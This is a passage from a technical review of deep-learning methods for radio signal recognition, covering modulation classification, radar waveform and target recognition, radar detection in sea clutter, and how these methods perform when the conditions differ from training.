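| TLDNN | 277,000 | 63.2% | 97.6% |
| FEA-T | 172,000 | 63.4% | 97.4% |
| MoEformer (their own) | 237,000 | 64.2% | 97.3% |

The new network's lead is small and depends on how its settings were chosen. Wang and colleagues tried seven combinations of signal lengths and used the best one's score in their main comparison. The other six averaged between 62.0% and 62.7%, below two of the older networks.

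Results differ between laboratories even when their networks are similar. Harper and colleagues rebuilt O'Shea and colleagues' residual network and got a peak accuracy of 93.7%, while Wang and colleagues got 95.9% from a network of almost the same size. RadioML has no official division into training and test data, so each group makes its own. Harper and colleagues published theirs to make comparison easier. They trained on a million examples and Wang and colleagues on about 1.5 million, so the rise in the best average accuracy from 63.7% in 2023 to 64.2% in 2026 may not reflect a better design.

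It is also unclear how many of the remaining errors a better network could avoid. The likelihood rule sets a ceiling on accuracy, but researchers who use deep learning have largely neglected to compare their networks with it, according to *AI for Wireless Waveform Recognition* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

### What the July 2026 survey found

In a July 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues tested eight networks on three RadioML datasets from 2016, repeating each test ten times with different random starting values. The best peak scores were 91.6% for an LSTM on 2016.10a, 93.5% for MCLDNN on 2016.10b, and 99.1% for MCLDNN on 2016.04c. Each was measured at a single favourable SNR, 12 dB for the LSTM and 18 dB for MCLDNN.

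Larger networks did not do better. The residual network had 3.1 million parameters and needed about 497 million arithmetic operations per signal, but scored worse than the much smaller recurrent and hybrid networks. MCLDNN had 108,000 parameters and needed 53 million operations. The smallest network, PET-CGDNN, had 72,000 parameters and gave some of the most consistent results across the ten runs. Network size and computation matter for a receiver on a drone or in a backpack, where power and memory are limited.

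The survey suggests that transformers hold up better than convolutional networks at low SNR, but none of the eight networks it tested was a transformer. It relies instead on results from other papers, which are hard to compare because they differ in their signals, noise and channels as well as their networks. One network in its tables exceeded 90% accuracy at −5 dB with five modulations, while another reached 69% at 3 dB with eight.

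All eight networks confused 16-QAM with 64-QAM, as the small gap between their cumulants would suggest. They also often labelled wideband FM as a form of AM called AM-DSB. Wang and colleagues attribute this second error to silences in the audio used to modulate the signals in the 2016 data. During a silence, both FM and AM reduce to a plain carrier. Their own network recognised fewer than half of the wideband FM signals even at 12 dB. With 11 modulations in the set, that error alone keeps overall accuracy below about 95%. A better network could not tell the two apart during silences, because the recordings don't contain the information needed to do so.

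### Flaws in the datasets, and replacements

The silences are one of several known problems with the 2016 data. In *Large Scale Radio Frequency Signal Classification*, Boegner, Gulati and colleagues (2022) report that the simulator used to generate the data applied the same sequence of random distortions to every modulation. A network could learn to undo that sequence, which would not help with real signals. They also object to training on signals as weak as −20 dB, since a network can learn nothing from them.

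They argue that the 2018 dataset has become too easy to memorise. When they trained EfficientNet, a modern image-recognition network, on it, the smallest version began to overfit almost at once. Randomly altering the training examples delayed this, but a larger version then scored about the same as the small one. Larger networks normally do better on a demanding dataset, so the researchers concluded that the 2018 signals were too simple to reveal differences between modern designs.

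Zhao and colleagues list further weaknesses in simulated benchmarks. The frequency errors are often too small, every recording has the same length, and the benchmarks cover 11 to 24 modulations, a fraction of those in use. The researchers call the result "laboratory performance inflation".

Researchers have proposed two main replacements. Boegner and colleagues built Sig53 with funding from a US government laboratory. It has 53 classes in six families, with distortions such as fading and frequency shifts applied independently to each signal. Its fixed validation set lets groups compare scores directly. The other replacement is RML22, a corrected successor to the 2016 data. Udaiwal, Baishya and colleagues (2024) write in *BiLSTM and Attention-Based Modulation Classification of Realistic Wireless Signals* that RML22 applies the distortions in the right order, replaces some arbitrary settings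 and models the source audio of analogue signals more carefully.

| Dataset | Modulations or classes | Samples per recording | SNR range | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadioML 2016.10a | 11 | 128 | −20 to 18 dB | 220,000 |
| RadioML 2016.10b | 10 | 128 | −20 to 18 dB | 1.2 million |
| RadioML 2018.01A | 24 | 1,024 | −20 to 30 dB | 2.5 million |
| Sig53, main training set | 53 | 4,096 | −2 to 30 dB | 5.3 million |
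| RML22 | 10 | 128 | −20 to 20 dB | 420,000 |

The networks did differ in accuracy on Sig53. EfficientNet's accuracy rose with size, from 62.8% to 67.5%, and a transformer reached 70.2% with fewer than half the parameters of the largest EfficientNet, although it needed about five times as many operations. Generating new signals throughout training raised the transformer's score to 71.2%. Nearly all the errors were between members of the same modulation family, such as two sizes of QAM. These scores aren't comparable with the similar ones for RadioML 2018, because Sig53 leaves out the weakest signals and has more than twice as many classes.

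On RML22, Udaiwal and colleagues tested a hybrid network with four parallel inputs (I and Q together, I alone, Q alone, and amplitude with phase), followed by a bidirectional LSTM and an attention layer. It was right 97.8% of the time at 16 dB, against 90.1% for a residual network and 82.4% for the small convolutional network published with the dataset. The comparison may favour the hybrid, since most of the other networks had been developed for the 2016 data. At 6 dB, the hybrid misidentified about a quarter of the 16-QAM and 64-QAM signals.

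O'Shea and colleagues sent 1.44 million signals between two radios in a laboratory and trained a network on 80% of them. The network correctly identified the modulation of 95.6% of the rest, at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 10 dB. This shows that the method can work on real radio hardware, although the two radios stood almost next to each other and the same pair produced both the training and the test data.

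### Radar waveforms

Recognising the modulation inside a radar pulse is a different problem, because the waveform is a fixed pattern, chosen to make echoes easier to measure, and carries no message. The network therefore identifies a shape, usually in a picture of the signal's energy over time and frequency. A chirp, for example, appears as a sloping line. Noise spreads over the whole picture while the chirp's energy stays on the line, so a network can often recognise the waveform even when the noise is stronger than the signal.

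Low-probability-of-intercept radars transmit weak, spread-out signals so that an enemy's receiver is less likely to notice them. In *Noise-Aware Ensemble Learning for Efficient Radar Modulation Recognition*, Park, Jeon and colleagues (2025), including engineers from the South Korean defence company LIG Nex1, tested a recogniser for twelve such waveforms. They trained it on 60,000 simulated pulses and tested it on pulses sent between two software-defined radios 13.5 metres apart.

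The system first runs each pulse through a small network. A second network then identifies which parts of the picture led to the answer. The signal should lie near the centre frequency. If the decisive parts are elsewhere, the first network was probably responding to noise, so the system passes the pulse to a deeper network. Easy pulses therefore take less computing than hard ones.

The system identified the waveform correctly 99.1% of the time at an SNR of about −4 dB and 55.4% of the time at about −15 dB. The second figure is far better than guessing among twelve waveforms, but too unreliable for a warning that a crew must act on. The other eight networks tested scored between 24.8% and 54.5% at −15 dB. Each test had only 1,200 pulses, so the system beat the next-best network by about 11 pulses, which could be due to chance. For the simulated training data, the researchers assumed that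 the receiver already had an accurate value for the pulse's centre frequency, which is harder to obtain when the signal is weak.

At low SNR the system often confused Frank codes with P3 and P1 with P4. All four are phase codes that imitate a chirp by changing the phase in small steps. The frequency of a P3 code rises smoothly, while that of a Frank code stays constant for several steps and then jumps, but the two patterns look the same at low SNR. P1 and P4 differ in the same way. P3 and P4 differ only by a constant shift in frequency, so an error in the estimated centre frequency can make one look like the other.

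Other groups also report confusion between P1 and P4 pulses. In one study that Huang and colleagues review, a network recognised 12 simulated waveforms with 75.3% accuracy at −14 dB, after a separate step to remove noise, but labelled about 27% of P1 pulses as P4. A jammer may work equally well against both, but the error could lead to a radar being misidentified if a threat library relies on the code to tell two radars apart.

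The radar evidence is harder to check than the communications evidence because most radar datasets are private. Huang and colleagues tested four networks on RadChar, a public set with five radar waveforms, and found that they usually recognised fewer than 90% of the pulses of each type at −12 dB. They caution that this result may not apply to other waveforms.

### Hybrids that report uncertainty

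A recogniser is more useful if it flags doubtful answers for its operator. Several groups now add a measure of uncertainty, and some combine networks with conventional signal processing. *An Uncertainty-Driven Hybrid Deep Learning Approach for Broad-Coverage RF Modulation Recognition* (Safak, Yerdeyatar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for 14 modulations.

A conventional calculation first estimates the signal's carrier frequency, bandwidth and power. A small convolutional network then identifies the modulation from a 32-by-32 image of the signal, which takes 0.138 milliseconds. A separate network processes the same image 30 times, with a random part of its units switched off each time. If the 30 results vary widely, the system sends the signal to a slower LSTM, which works on the original samples and takes 15.2 milliseconds.

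In simulation, the convolutional network alone classified 83.3% of signals correctly, and the whole system 92.6%. These figures come from different sets of simulated signals, which may explain some of the difference. The system sent 38% of the signals to the LSTM, which works out to an average of about 6.6 milliseconds per signal, less than half the time needed to use the LSTM for every signal.

The uncertainty measure helps identify wrong answers but is far from reliable. Its AUROC was 0.78, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one 78% of the time. Chance would give 0.5 and a perfect measure 1. Some confident answers are therefore still wrong. Safak and colleagues also designed the system to reject signals unlike any in its training data, but left a full test of this for later work.

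Expert rules play little part in the decision, despite the name "hybrid", because the frequency, bandwidth and power estimates are reported with the answer but do not help to choose it. The paper also tests a purely rule-based recogniser, which was right only 9.6% of the time at 20 dB, barely above the 7% expected from guessing. This result is weak evidence about expert methods in general, because O'Shea and colleagues' expert statistics reached 94.6% on an easier set of modulations.

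### Identifying the transmitter from its hardware

A network can identify an individual transmitter because even radios of the same model with the same settings differ slightly in their components. One oscillator runs a little faster than another, an amplifier distorts strong signals slightly more, or the circuits for I and Q have slightly different gains. These flaws form a radio fingerprint. The usual method is to train a network on labelled transmissions from each device to tell the devices apart, much as in modulation recognition, except that the signal type is usually known already.

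The differences are small compared with the noise. If a QPSK transmitter amplifies I by 2% more than Q, a point that should lie at 45 degrees lies at about 44.4 degrees. At an SNR of 25 dB, noise scatters each received point by about 2.3 degrees, so one symbol is not enough to detect the flaw. Averaging over 256 symbols reduces the error to about 0.14 degrees, which is small enough to detect it. At 10 dB the same average has an error of 0.8 degrees, which is larger than the flaw, and the receiver would need about 32 times as many symbols to match the precision at 25 dB.

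White and colleagues' scores fell steeply between 25 and 10 dB, which fits this pattern. Modulation recognisers generally tolerate far more noise, because modulations differ from one another much more than devices do.

Fingerprints can also distort tests of modulation recognition. Zhao and colleagues warn that filters in real transmitters vary by manufacturer, and a network may use these differences as clues. If every QPSK example in a dataset came from one radio and every 16-QAM example from another, a network could score well by recognising the radio instead of the modulation. Researchers can guard against this by having each device send every modulation and by testing on devices not used in training.

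## Laboratory tests of learned radar detection and target recognition

Unlike a modulation recogniser, a radar detector must keep its false alarm rate at a low value that the engineer chose in advance. Laboratory tests therefore report the detection probability, which is the share of targets that the detector finds, at a stated false alarm rate and signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR). The SCR is the power of the target's echo divided by that of the surrounding clutter. Target recognisers work on targets that a detector has already found. Researchers score these recognisers by accuracy, as they do modulation recognisers.

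### From an echo to a score

A learned detector uses a network's score for each cell in place of the power that a CFAR detector measures. The score should be high when the cell contains a target and low when it doesn't, and the detector compares it with a threshold.

The network's input can be a range profile, a pulse sequence or a range-Doppler map. A range profile lists the echoes of one pulse by distance, so it shows how each range cell compares with its neighbours. A pulse sequence holds the echoes from one cell over several successive pulses. A target moving at a steady speed shifts the echo's phase by the same amount from pulse to pulse, while sea waves shift it irregularly. A range-Doppler map is a grid of distance against speed, made by using a Fourier transform to sort the echoes in every range cell by speed. Zhu and colleagues describe a network that takes a patch of such a map,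 decides whether it contains a target, and outputs the target's offset from the centre of the patch.

Most networks learn from examples of both clutter and targets, but Bai, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Complex VAE with Heavy-Tailed Likelihood for Radar Target Detection in Sea Clutter*, trained theirs on clutter alone, which is much easier to collect. Their network takes the I/Q samples of 16 successive pulses from one range cell, compresses them to four complex numbers and tries to rebuild the original sequence from them. Because it has seen only clutter, it rebuilds a target's echo badly, and the size of the error serves as the detection score. A few very strong wave echoes could dominate training, so the researchers chose a loss that gives an example less weight the worse the network rebuilds it.

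### Setting the threshold

Engineers set the threshold by running the network on N target-free cells, sorting the scores from highest to lowest, and taking the score at position N × Pfa, where Pfa is the desired false alarm rate. *Radar Detection through Rectified Flow Matching* (2026), a study on simulated clutter, used 10,000 target-free examples and a false alarm rate of 1%, so its threshold was roughly the 100th highest score.

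A false-alarm rate of 1% is easy to calibrate but far too high for most radars. Several of the studies below rely on a coastal radar that sends 2,000 pulses a second. If a detector decides separately on 1,000 range cells after each pulse, it makes two million decisions a second. It would raise 20,000 false alarms a second at a rate of 1%, and 20 at a rate of one in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). Even 20 is too many for an operator, so a radar would also have to combine pulses or wait for repeated detections.

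With 100,000 target-free cells, the threshold for a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁵ is the single highest score, so one freak wave in the recording would push it far up. If the cells are independent, the true false alarm rate of such a threshold lies between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵ nine times out of ten. The relative error is about 1/√n, where n is the number of scores above the threshold, so fixing the rate to within about 10% takes 100 such scores, or ten million cells. In practice even more cells are needed, because neighbouring cells and successive pulses of sea clutter resemble each other.

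Many datasets are much smaller than this. *When marine radar target detection meets pretrained large language models* (2025) describes a detector that adapts a language model, a network first trained on text, to recordings of the sea made in 1993 by the Canadian radar IPIX. Each dataset supplied just over 9,000 clutter examples, and the researchers set the false alarm rate at 0.002, which leaves at most about 18 examples above the threshold. The examples also overlap, since each covers 512 pulses but starts only 128 pulses after the previous one. The data could not have shown whether the detector met a rate of 10⁻⁵, because 9,000 examples would then produce only 0.09 false alarms on average.

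It also matters whether the threshold is set on the test recording or on an earlier one, as it would be in use. Bai and colleagues set theirs on one recording of the sea and tested on another, and the false alarm rate stayed near the intended 1%. But the time stamps in the recordings' file names are only 22 seconds apart, so the sea had little time to change.

### Detection in measured sea clutter

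Sea clutter violates the assumptions behind the basic constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, so it is a natural test for learned detectors. Researchers usually add simulated targets to real radar recordings of the sea so that they can set the signal-to-clutter ratio exactly.

Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Radar Intelligent Detection with Coarse-Grained Labels*, compared a transformer with cell-averaging, ordered-statistic, greatest-of and smallest-of CFAR detectors. The clutter came from a single recording by a coastal radar at Yantai, China, and the SCR ranged from 0 to 11 dB. The transformer found more targets than all four CFAR detectors at every SCR while keeping false alarms low. At 10 dB it found 99.99% of the targets with a false alarm rate of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷.

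The test design favoured the network. The simulated targets were always at the same two ranges, so the network could partly learn where to look. The training and test data also came from the same recording. The network's threshold was fixed at 0.5, so the network and the CFAR detectors were not compared at the same false alarm rate.

The same group's follow-up, *Background-Guided Training of Intelligent Radar Target Detectors Under Incomplete Label Supervision* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), was stricter. It placed the targets at random ranges in training and used six Yantai recordings of rough seas (sea state 5). The group trained on the first 40% of each recording, validated on the next 20% and tested on the last 40%. They used target-free cells in the test data to set thresholds for false alarm rates down to 10⁻⁵. The table shows the share of targets each detector found from a single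 pulse at a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁵.

| SCR | Statistical background model alone | Earlier network | New network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 dB | 0.00% | 0.40% | 91.39% |
| −3 dB | 0.02% | 2.74% | 95.04% |
| −1 dB | 0.11% | 14.16% | 97.92% |
| 1 dB | 0.22% | 43.47% | 98.89% |

The study includes no standard CFAR detector, and the nearest equivalent is the background model, which estimates the clutter in each cell from other cells and measures how far the echo departs from it. Its poor scores are close to what theory predicts for a power threshold. In exponential clutter of known strength, a threshold set for a 10⁻⁵ false-alarm probability detects a steady echo at 1 dB only about 0.12% of the time, and the echo must reach about 12.5 dB to be detected 90% of the time. The new network detects more than 90% of echoes at −5 dB, a gain of roughly 17 dB over that threshold, or a factor of 50 in echo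 power.

A gain that large from one pulse calls for caution. Part of it may come from the sea, because a few strong waves raise the average clutter power used to calculate the SCR, while most cells have less clutter than that average. Part may come from the simulation. Training and test echoes are perfect copies of the radar's pulse, computed from the same formula, so the network may rely on features that the echo of a rolling boat would not have. Zang and colleagues say their method mainly suits point targets, which are small enough to act as a single reflector.

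The advantage over classical methods is much smaller when the classical detector uses a good model of the clutter. *Data-Driven Likelihood-Ratio Construction for Radar Detection via Bernstein Induction Operators* (2026) presents a detector that uses no neural network and estimates the clutter's distribution directly from 50,000 measured samples. The paper compares it with a likelihood-ratio test based on the K-distribution, a standard formula for sea clutter, fitted to the same samples. For steady simulated targets at −6 dB, the data-driven detector found 18.0% and the K-distribution detector 16.7%. The researchers used separate radar scans for training, setting the threshold and testing, which makes this small gain more credible than many larger ones.

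Networks do not always beat classical detectors. *Hermitian Positive Definite Neural Networks for Matrix-CFAR Geometric Signal Detection* (2026) describes a network that takes over a slow calculation in a classical detector. The researchers trained it on simulated clutter and applied it unchanged to IPIX recordings at a false alarm rate of 1%. It beat one version of the classical detector, roughly equalled another and did worse than a third.

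### Training without reliable labels

Training normally requires a label for every range cell, and for real recordings nobody knows where every target was. Researchers can track a cooperating boat, but they have to convert its position into a range cell, correct for delays inside the radar and match the clocks. The Yantai radar separates objects about 6 metres apart in range. A boat moving at 10 metres a second covers that distance in 0.6 seconds, so a clock error of one second puts the label in the wrong cell. Any boats they did not track are wrongly labelled as clutter.

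Both Yantai studies therefore trained on coarse labels, which show only whether a stretch of range cells contains a target. The first method takes two overlapping crops of the same stretch, shifted by a known number of cells. It treats the highest-scoring cell in one crop as the target, uses the shift to find the same cell in the other crop, and trains the network to give that cell a high score too. Without the paired crops or the shift rule, the detector found fewer than 1% of targets at 10 dB. If a strong wave scores highest, however, the network learns to treat waves as targets.

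The background-guided method avoids this by using the separate statistical model to choose the likely target cells. It marks the two cells that differ most from ordinary clutter, giving the first a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. At an SCR of 0 dB and a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, the network trained on these labels found 98.3% of targets, compared with 58.4% for a version that labelled its own training data.

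Exact labels still gave better results. A detector with the same design but a label for every cell reached the same detection probability with echoes 5 to 6 dB weaker on average. The first method performed about 19 dB worse than this fully labelled detector, although the original study had reported that it matched its own fully labelled counterpart from 3 dB upwards. The two studies used different sea states, target positions, false alarm rates and reference detectors, so the size of such a gap depends heavily on the test setup.

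The detector trained on exact labels lost more sensitivity than any other method on stretches with two targets, because its training stretches had contained at most one. Zang and colleagues' background-guided detector lost only about 1 dB, because its training set included two-target examples made by adding pairs of recordings together.

Labels can also be wrong. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection*, prove that a network can tolerate many random errors if its loss is symmetric, meaning that the losses for all possible labels always add up to the same constant. Suppose there are two classes, a fraction φ of the labels are wrong at random, L is the loss against the true label and C is the constant. The loss against the wrong label is then C − L, so the average training loss is

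(1 − φ)L + φ(C − L) = (1 − 2φ)L + φC

If φ is less than one half, this falls whenever L falls, so the best network is the same as it would be with perfect labels. The usual loss lacks this property. It grows without limit as a network grows more confident that a label is wrong, which pushes the network to fit the wrong labels.

In tests on Yantai recordings at a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁴, detection stayed fairly steady with the symmetric loss until nearly half the labels were wrong, but fell markedly with the usual loss. Wrong labels on clutter did more damage than wrong labels on targets, since most of the training examples were clutter. The proof does not cover cases in which labellers miss most of the faint targets, because more than half the labels for those targets are then wrong.

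### Telling drones from birds

A small drone and a large bird can return radar echoes of similar strength and fly at similar speeds. Their moving parts can help tell them apart, because each part adds its own Doppler shift to that of the body. Engineers call this pattern micro-Doppler.

A drone rotor with a radius of 12 centimetres that turns 100 times a second has a tip speed of about 75 metres a second. At 24 gigahertz, the tip shifts the echo's frequency up or down by as much as 12 kilohertz, while a body moving at 10 metres a second shifts it by 1.6 kilohertz. With two blades per rotor, the strongest blade echoes recur about 200 times a second. A bird's wings move at a few metres a second and beat perhaps five or ten times a second. On a plot of frequency against time, the drone appears as a line with a wide, faint band on both sides, and the bird as a line that thickens and thins with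 each wingbeat. A neural network can learn to tell these patterns apart much as it learns to tell radar waveforms apart.

The radar's settings limit what the picture shows. The drone recordings in Zang and colleagues' study of wrong labels come from a radar near 24 gigahertz that repeats its signal every 0.3 milliseconds. It can measure speeds unambiguously only up to about 10 metres a second, so echoes from faster blades appear at the wrong speeds and overlap the rest of the picture. The network's usual input of 64 repetitions lasts 19 milliseconds, long enough for about four blade echoes but less than a fifth of a wingbeat. Recognising a bird by its wingbeat therefore takes a longer recording, and a gliding bird has no wingbeat to detect. Blade echoes are also much weaker than the echo from the drone's body, so they are the first to be lost in the noise as the drone gets further away.

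The recordings cover six types of drone, one of them fixed-wing, and no birds. They can test whether a network distinguishes one drone from another, but not how often it would mistake a bird for a drone.

### Vehicles in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground by day or night and through cloud. An aircraft or satellite sends pulses as it flies past, and a computer combines the echoes from many points along the path as if one very long antenna had received them. The resolution in the distance direction equals the speed of light divided by twice the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 1,200 megahertz gives 12.5 centimetres. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, where corners and flat surfaces reflect the pulse straight back, with a dark shadow behind it. The points can change when the vehicle turns by a few degrees.

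*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical three-stage recognition system to MIT Lincoln Laboratory in 1993. The first stage quickly discards ground that obviously holds no target. The second separates targets from natural clutter in what remains, and the third identifies the type of each target. The best-known vehicle benchmarks test only the third stage.

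The US military's research agencies released the MSTAR dataset in the 1990s. It contains airborne radar images of ten types of military vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer. Each image shows one vehicle at its centre. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard protocol, in which a network trains on 2,747 images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and is tested on 2,425 taken at 15 degrees. Networks now score about 99%, which leaves little room to tell a better method from a worse one.

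Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies in the field still rely on the MSTAR dataset. They used a drone-mounted radar to build a larger replacement at China's National University of Defense Technology.

| | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10 military types | 40 civilian types: cars, vans, buses, trucks and special vehicles |
| Scenes | Grass | City, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil |
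| Downward viewing angles | 15°, 17°, 30° and 45° | 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° |
| Resolution | 0.3 m | 0.12 to 0.15 m |
| Position of vehicle | Centre of the image | Shifted at random |
| Images | 14,557 | 194,324 |

The last figure overstates the difference. It includes each image twice, once for each of two coordinate systems, so the public release has about 97,000 distinct images (Shaya 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*).

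Shaya ran modern networks on both datasets under matched conditions. The first network in the table below was pretrained on photographs, and SARATR-X on about 180,000 radar images.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | ConvNeXt-Small | 99.1% |
| MSTAR | SARATR-X | 99.1% |
| MSTAR | Small network with no earlier training | 80.6% |
| ATRNet-STAR | ConvNeXt-Small | 90.8% |
| ATRNet-STAR | SARATR-X | 91.3% |

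Random guessing would score 10% on MSTAR and 2.5% on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya used at most 800 ATRNet-STAR training images per vehicle. Liu and colleagues' own ConvNeXt-type network scored 96.0% with all the training data, so this larger benchmark also leaves little room for improvement when training and test conditions match. The small network's 80.6% on MSTAR suggests that the usual 99% depends in good part on earlier training on other images or on a better design.

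Wrong labels are a problem here too, because identifying a vehicle in a radar image takes an expert. When Fu and colleagues replaced 40% of the MSTAR training labels with random wrong ones, an ordinary network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell to 77.9%. Their method scored 98.1%. It trains two networks, each of which selects reliable-looking labels for the other to learn from, and adds measurements of the vehicle's bright points to the image. Human labellers are more likely to confuse similar vehicles, such as the T-62 and the T-72. With wrong labels of that kind, the ordinary network scored 76.9% and their method 90.7%.

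The benchmarks leave out much of the task. Every test image contains one vehicle from a known list, so the network never has to reject a rock, a building or an unlisted vehicle. The standard MSTAR test uses the same individual vehicles for training and testing, seen from angles only two degrees apart. The main ATRNet-STAR test divides the images at random, so nearly identical views of the same vehicle appear in both the training and test sets. Shaya also found that networks get part of their score from the ground around the vehicle and that accuracy drops at unfamiliar viewing angles.

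The scenes in ATRNet-STAR are more varied but still simplified. Liu and colleagues parked the vehicles set distances apart, collected most of the data at night in light wind and without rain, and could not label some vehicles that were largely hidden by buildings or trees. All 40 vehicles are civilian, so the dataset cannot test whether a network can tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

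## What happens when the conditions change

Most of the scores in the last two sections come from tests under the same conditions as the training data. Accuracy after conditions change is more useful for judging how a system will perform in the field, but far fewer researchers have measured it. Their results range from little better than guessing to about 95%, depending on what changed and how varied the training data were.

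### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Snoap, Popescu and Spooner (2023), in *On Deep Learning Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals Using Raw I/Q Data*, trained a residual network and a plain convolutional network separately on two public datasets that different people had generated by different methods. One was RadioML 2018 and the other was a simulated set from the CSP Blog, a website on signal processing. Both contain BPSK, QPSK, 8-PSK, 16-QAM, 64-QAM and 256-QAM. When the training and test signals came from the same dataset, accuracy rose with the SNR as usual.

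When trained on RadioML and tested on the other set, both networks were right about 20% of the time at every SNR. Guessing among six modulations would score 17%. Training on the other set and testing on RadioML gave better but still poor results. Accuracy jumped at around 0 dB and levelled off at about 50% for the residual network and 60% for the plain one. The residual network could still recognise BPSK, QPSK and 256-QAM, and the plain network could also recognise 8-PSK.

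Noise explains little of the failure, because accuracy stayed flat as signal strength increased. The CSP Blog signals are weaker than their labels suggest, though, because the labels include only the noise inside the signal's own band. RadioML's labels include the noise across the whole recording, and on that scale the strongest CSP Blog signals are at about 5 dB instead of 13 dB.

Snoap and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned peculiarities of their training set rather than the features that define each modulation. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a network relies on whatever separates the classes in its training data, even if it is irrelevant to the task. If all the training signals had the same number of samples per symbol, a network could learn filters that fit only that spacing and fail on a faster or slower signal. The difference between the two directions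 fits this explanation, because the CSP Blog signals vary more in symbol rate, pulse shape, frequency mismatch and power, and so contain fewer accidental patterns to learn. The researchers did not test which of these variations mattered.

Joly and colleagues measured a drop from 61.4% to 23.2% on real radios, and there too stronger signals brought no steady improvement. A listener normally deals with a poor result by moving closer or using a better antenna, but neither would have helped here.

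### Tests in which accuracy held up

Recognisers can do well on real signals. In *The Importance of Being Earnest*, de Vrieze, Simić and Mähönen (2018) recorded 250,000 transmissions in a small office at 5.75 gigahertz, in five classes: BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM, 64-QAM and OFDM, which spreads data over many narrow carriers. Their recogniser calculated twelve statistics for each recording, including the cumulant C42, and used a support vector machine rather than a neural network to draw straight boundaries between the classes. It was right 97.9% of the time at SNRs from 0 to 20 dB, and nearly all its errors were confusions between 16-QAM and 64-QAM.

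The training and test recordings for that score came from the same instruments in the same office. Each recording lasted a millisecond, or 10,000 symbols, which is much longer than a RadioML recording and enough to separate 16-QAM from 64-QAM by their cumulants. The researchers had also corrected the frequency mismatch to within 100 hertz, which is harder to do when the sender isn't cooperating.

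They then changed the conditions one at a time, and accuracy fell by very different amounts:

- Changing the hardware cost about 4 points. A recogniser trained on cheap software-defined radios scored 93.2% on laboratory instruments, and one trained on the instruments scored 93.6% on the cheap radios.
- Training only on signals at 10 dB and testing from 0 to 20 dB reduced accuracy to 63.1%.
- Training without interference and testing with a second transmitter on the same frequency reduced accuracy to about 70%. When the interfering signal was only 5 dB weaker than the wanted one, accuracy was about 40%, where guessing would give 20%.

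Interference did much less harm when the training data included it. Average accuracy was then between 95.9% and 97.8%, depending on the interfering modulation.

de Vrieze and colleagues traced the losses to the statistics themselves. Most of the twelve change with the noise level, so boundaries drawn at 10 dB are in the wrong place at 0 dB. The noise-corrected C42 stays constant as noise increases, but interference breaks the correction, because the receiver counts the interferer's power as part of the signal. The researchers expected that a more complex classifier would not change their overall conclusions. The later results with neural networks are consistent with that.

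*RF Signal Classification with Synthetic Training Data and its Real-World Performance* (Scholl, 2022) is stronger evidence that a recogniser can cope with a change of conditions. Scholl trained a network only on simulated signals and tested it on about 135,000 real recordings from a public shortwave receiver at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The recordings covered many stations, times of day and seasons. The task was to recognise 20 types of signal, including Morse code, radio fax, voice and several kinds of teleprinter.

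Scholl built eleven training sets of 120,000 signals each, adding one kind of distortion at a time, and trained five networks on each. The networks trained on clean signals reached just over 40% accuracy on the real recordings. Random frequency errors of up to 250 hertz greatly improved accuracy. A wide range of noise levels, filters like those in receivers, and simulated fading also clearly helped. Random phase shifts, small errors in the sample rate and bursts of lightning-like noise made little difference. The best networks reached 95% at high SNR. Three models of fading gave nearly the same result, so the simulation did not have to match the real channel exactly.

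Henneke and Kurth (2025), in *Approaching Domain Generalization with Embeddings for Robust Discrimination and Recognition*, tested a network on types of signal that were not in its training data. They invented 1,000 wireless protocols, each with its own modulation, symbol rate and frame structure, and trained the network to tell them apart. They then used it to turn any signal into 128 numbers, called an embedding, which should be similar for signals of the same type. The test set had 880 real bursts of 18 types, mostly Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and the control and video links of drones.

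The researchers compared every pair of bursts and counted two as the same type if the distance between them was below a threshold. With the threshold set to wrongly match one in 10,000 pairs of different types, the best kind of network found 58% of the true matches on average, compared with 12% for a set of 26 conventional statistics, including cumulants. A small classifier trained on the embeddings of some of the real bursts performed about as well as larger networks trained directly on the real signals, although the larger networks did better in some cases.

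The test was easier than field use. Henneke and Kurth selected only bursts above 23 dB and simulated weaker ones by adding noise. Ten of the 18 types also came from a single transmitter, so bursts of the same type may have resembled each other partly because they came from the same device.

### What differed between the studies

| Study | Training data | Test data | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
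| Snoap and colleagues | RadioML 2018 | CSP Blog set | 6 | About 20% at every SNR |
| Snoap and colleagues | CSP Blog set | RadioML 2018 | 6 | About 50% to 60% at high SNR |
| Joly and colleagues | RadioML 2018 | Real radios in a shielded room | 24 | 23.2% on average |
| de Vrieze and colleagues | Real signals without interference | Real signals with interference | 5 | About 70% on average |
| de Vrieze and colleagues | Real signals, one type of hardware | Real signals, the other type | 5 | About 93% on average |
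| Scholl | Simulated signals with many distortions | Real shortwave signals | 20 | Up to 95% at high SNR |

Scholl's 95% and Joly and colleagues' 23.2% are not directly comparable, because the first applies to strong signals and the second is an average that includes signals buried in noise. There would still be a gap if both were measured on strong signals, because Joly and colleagues' network did not do consistently better on those.

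The variety of the training data probably explains most of the difference. The best evidence is Scholl's experiment, in which accuracy more than doubled while the network design and the test recordings stayed the same. De Vrieze and colleagues saw the same effect with noise levels and interference. On this view, RadioML's narrow range of conditions is a bigger problem than its use of simulated data.

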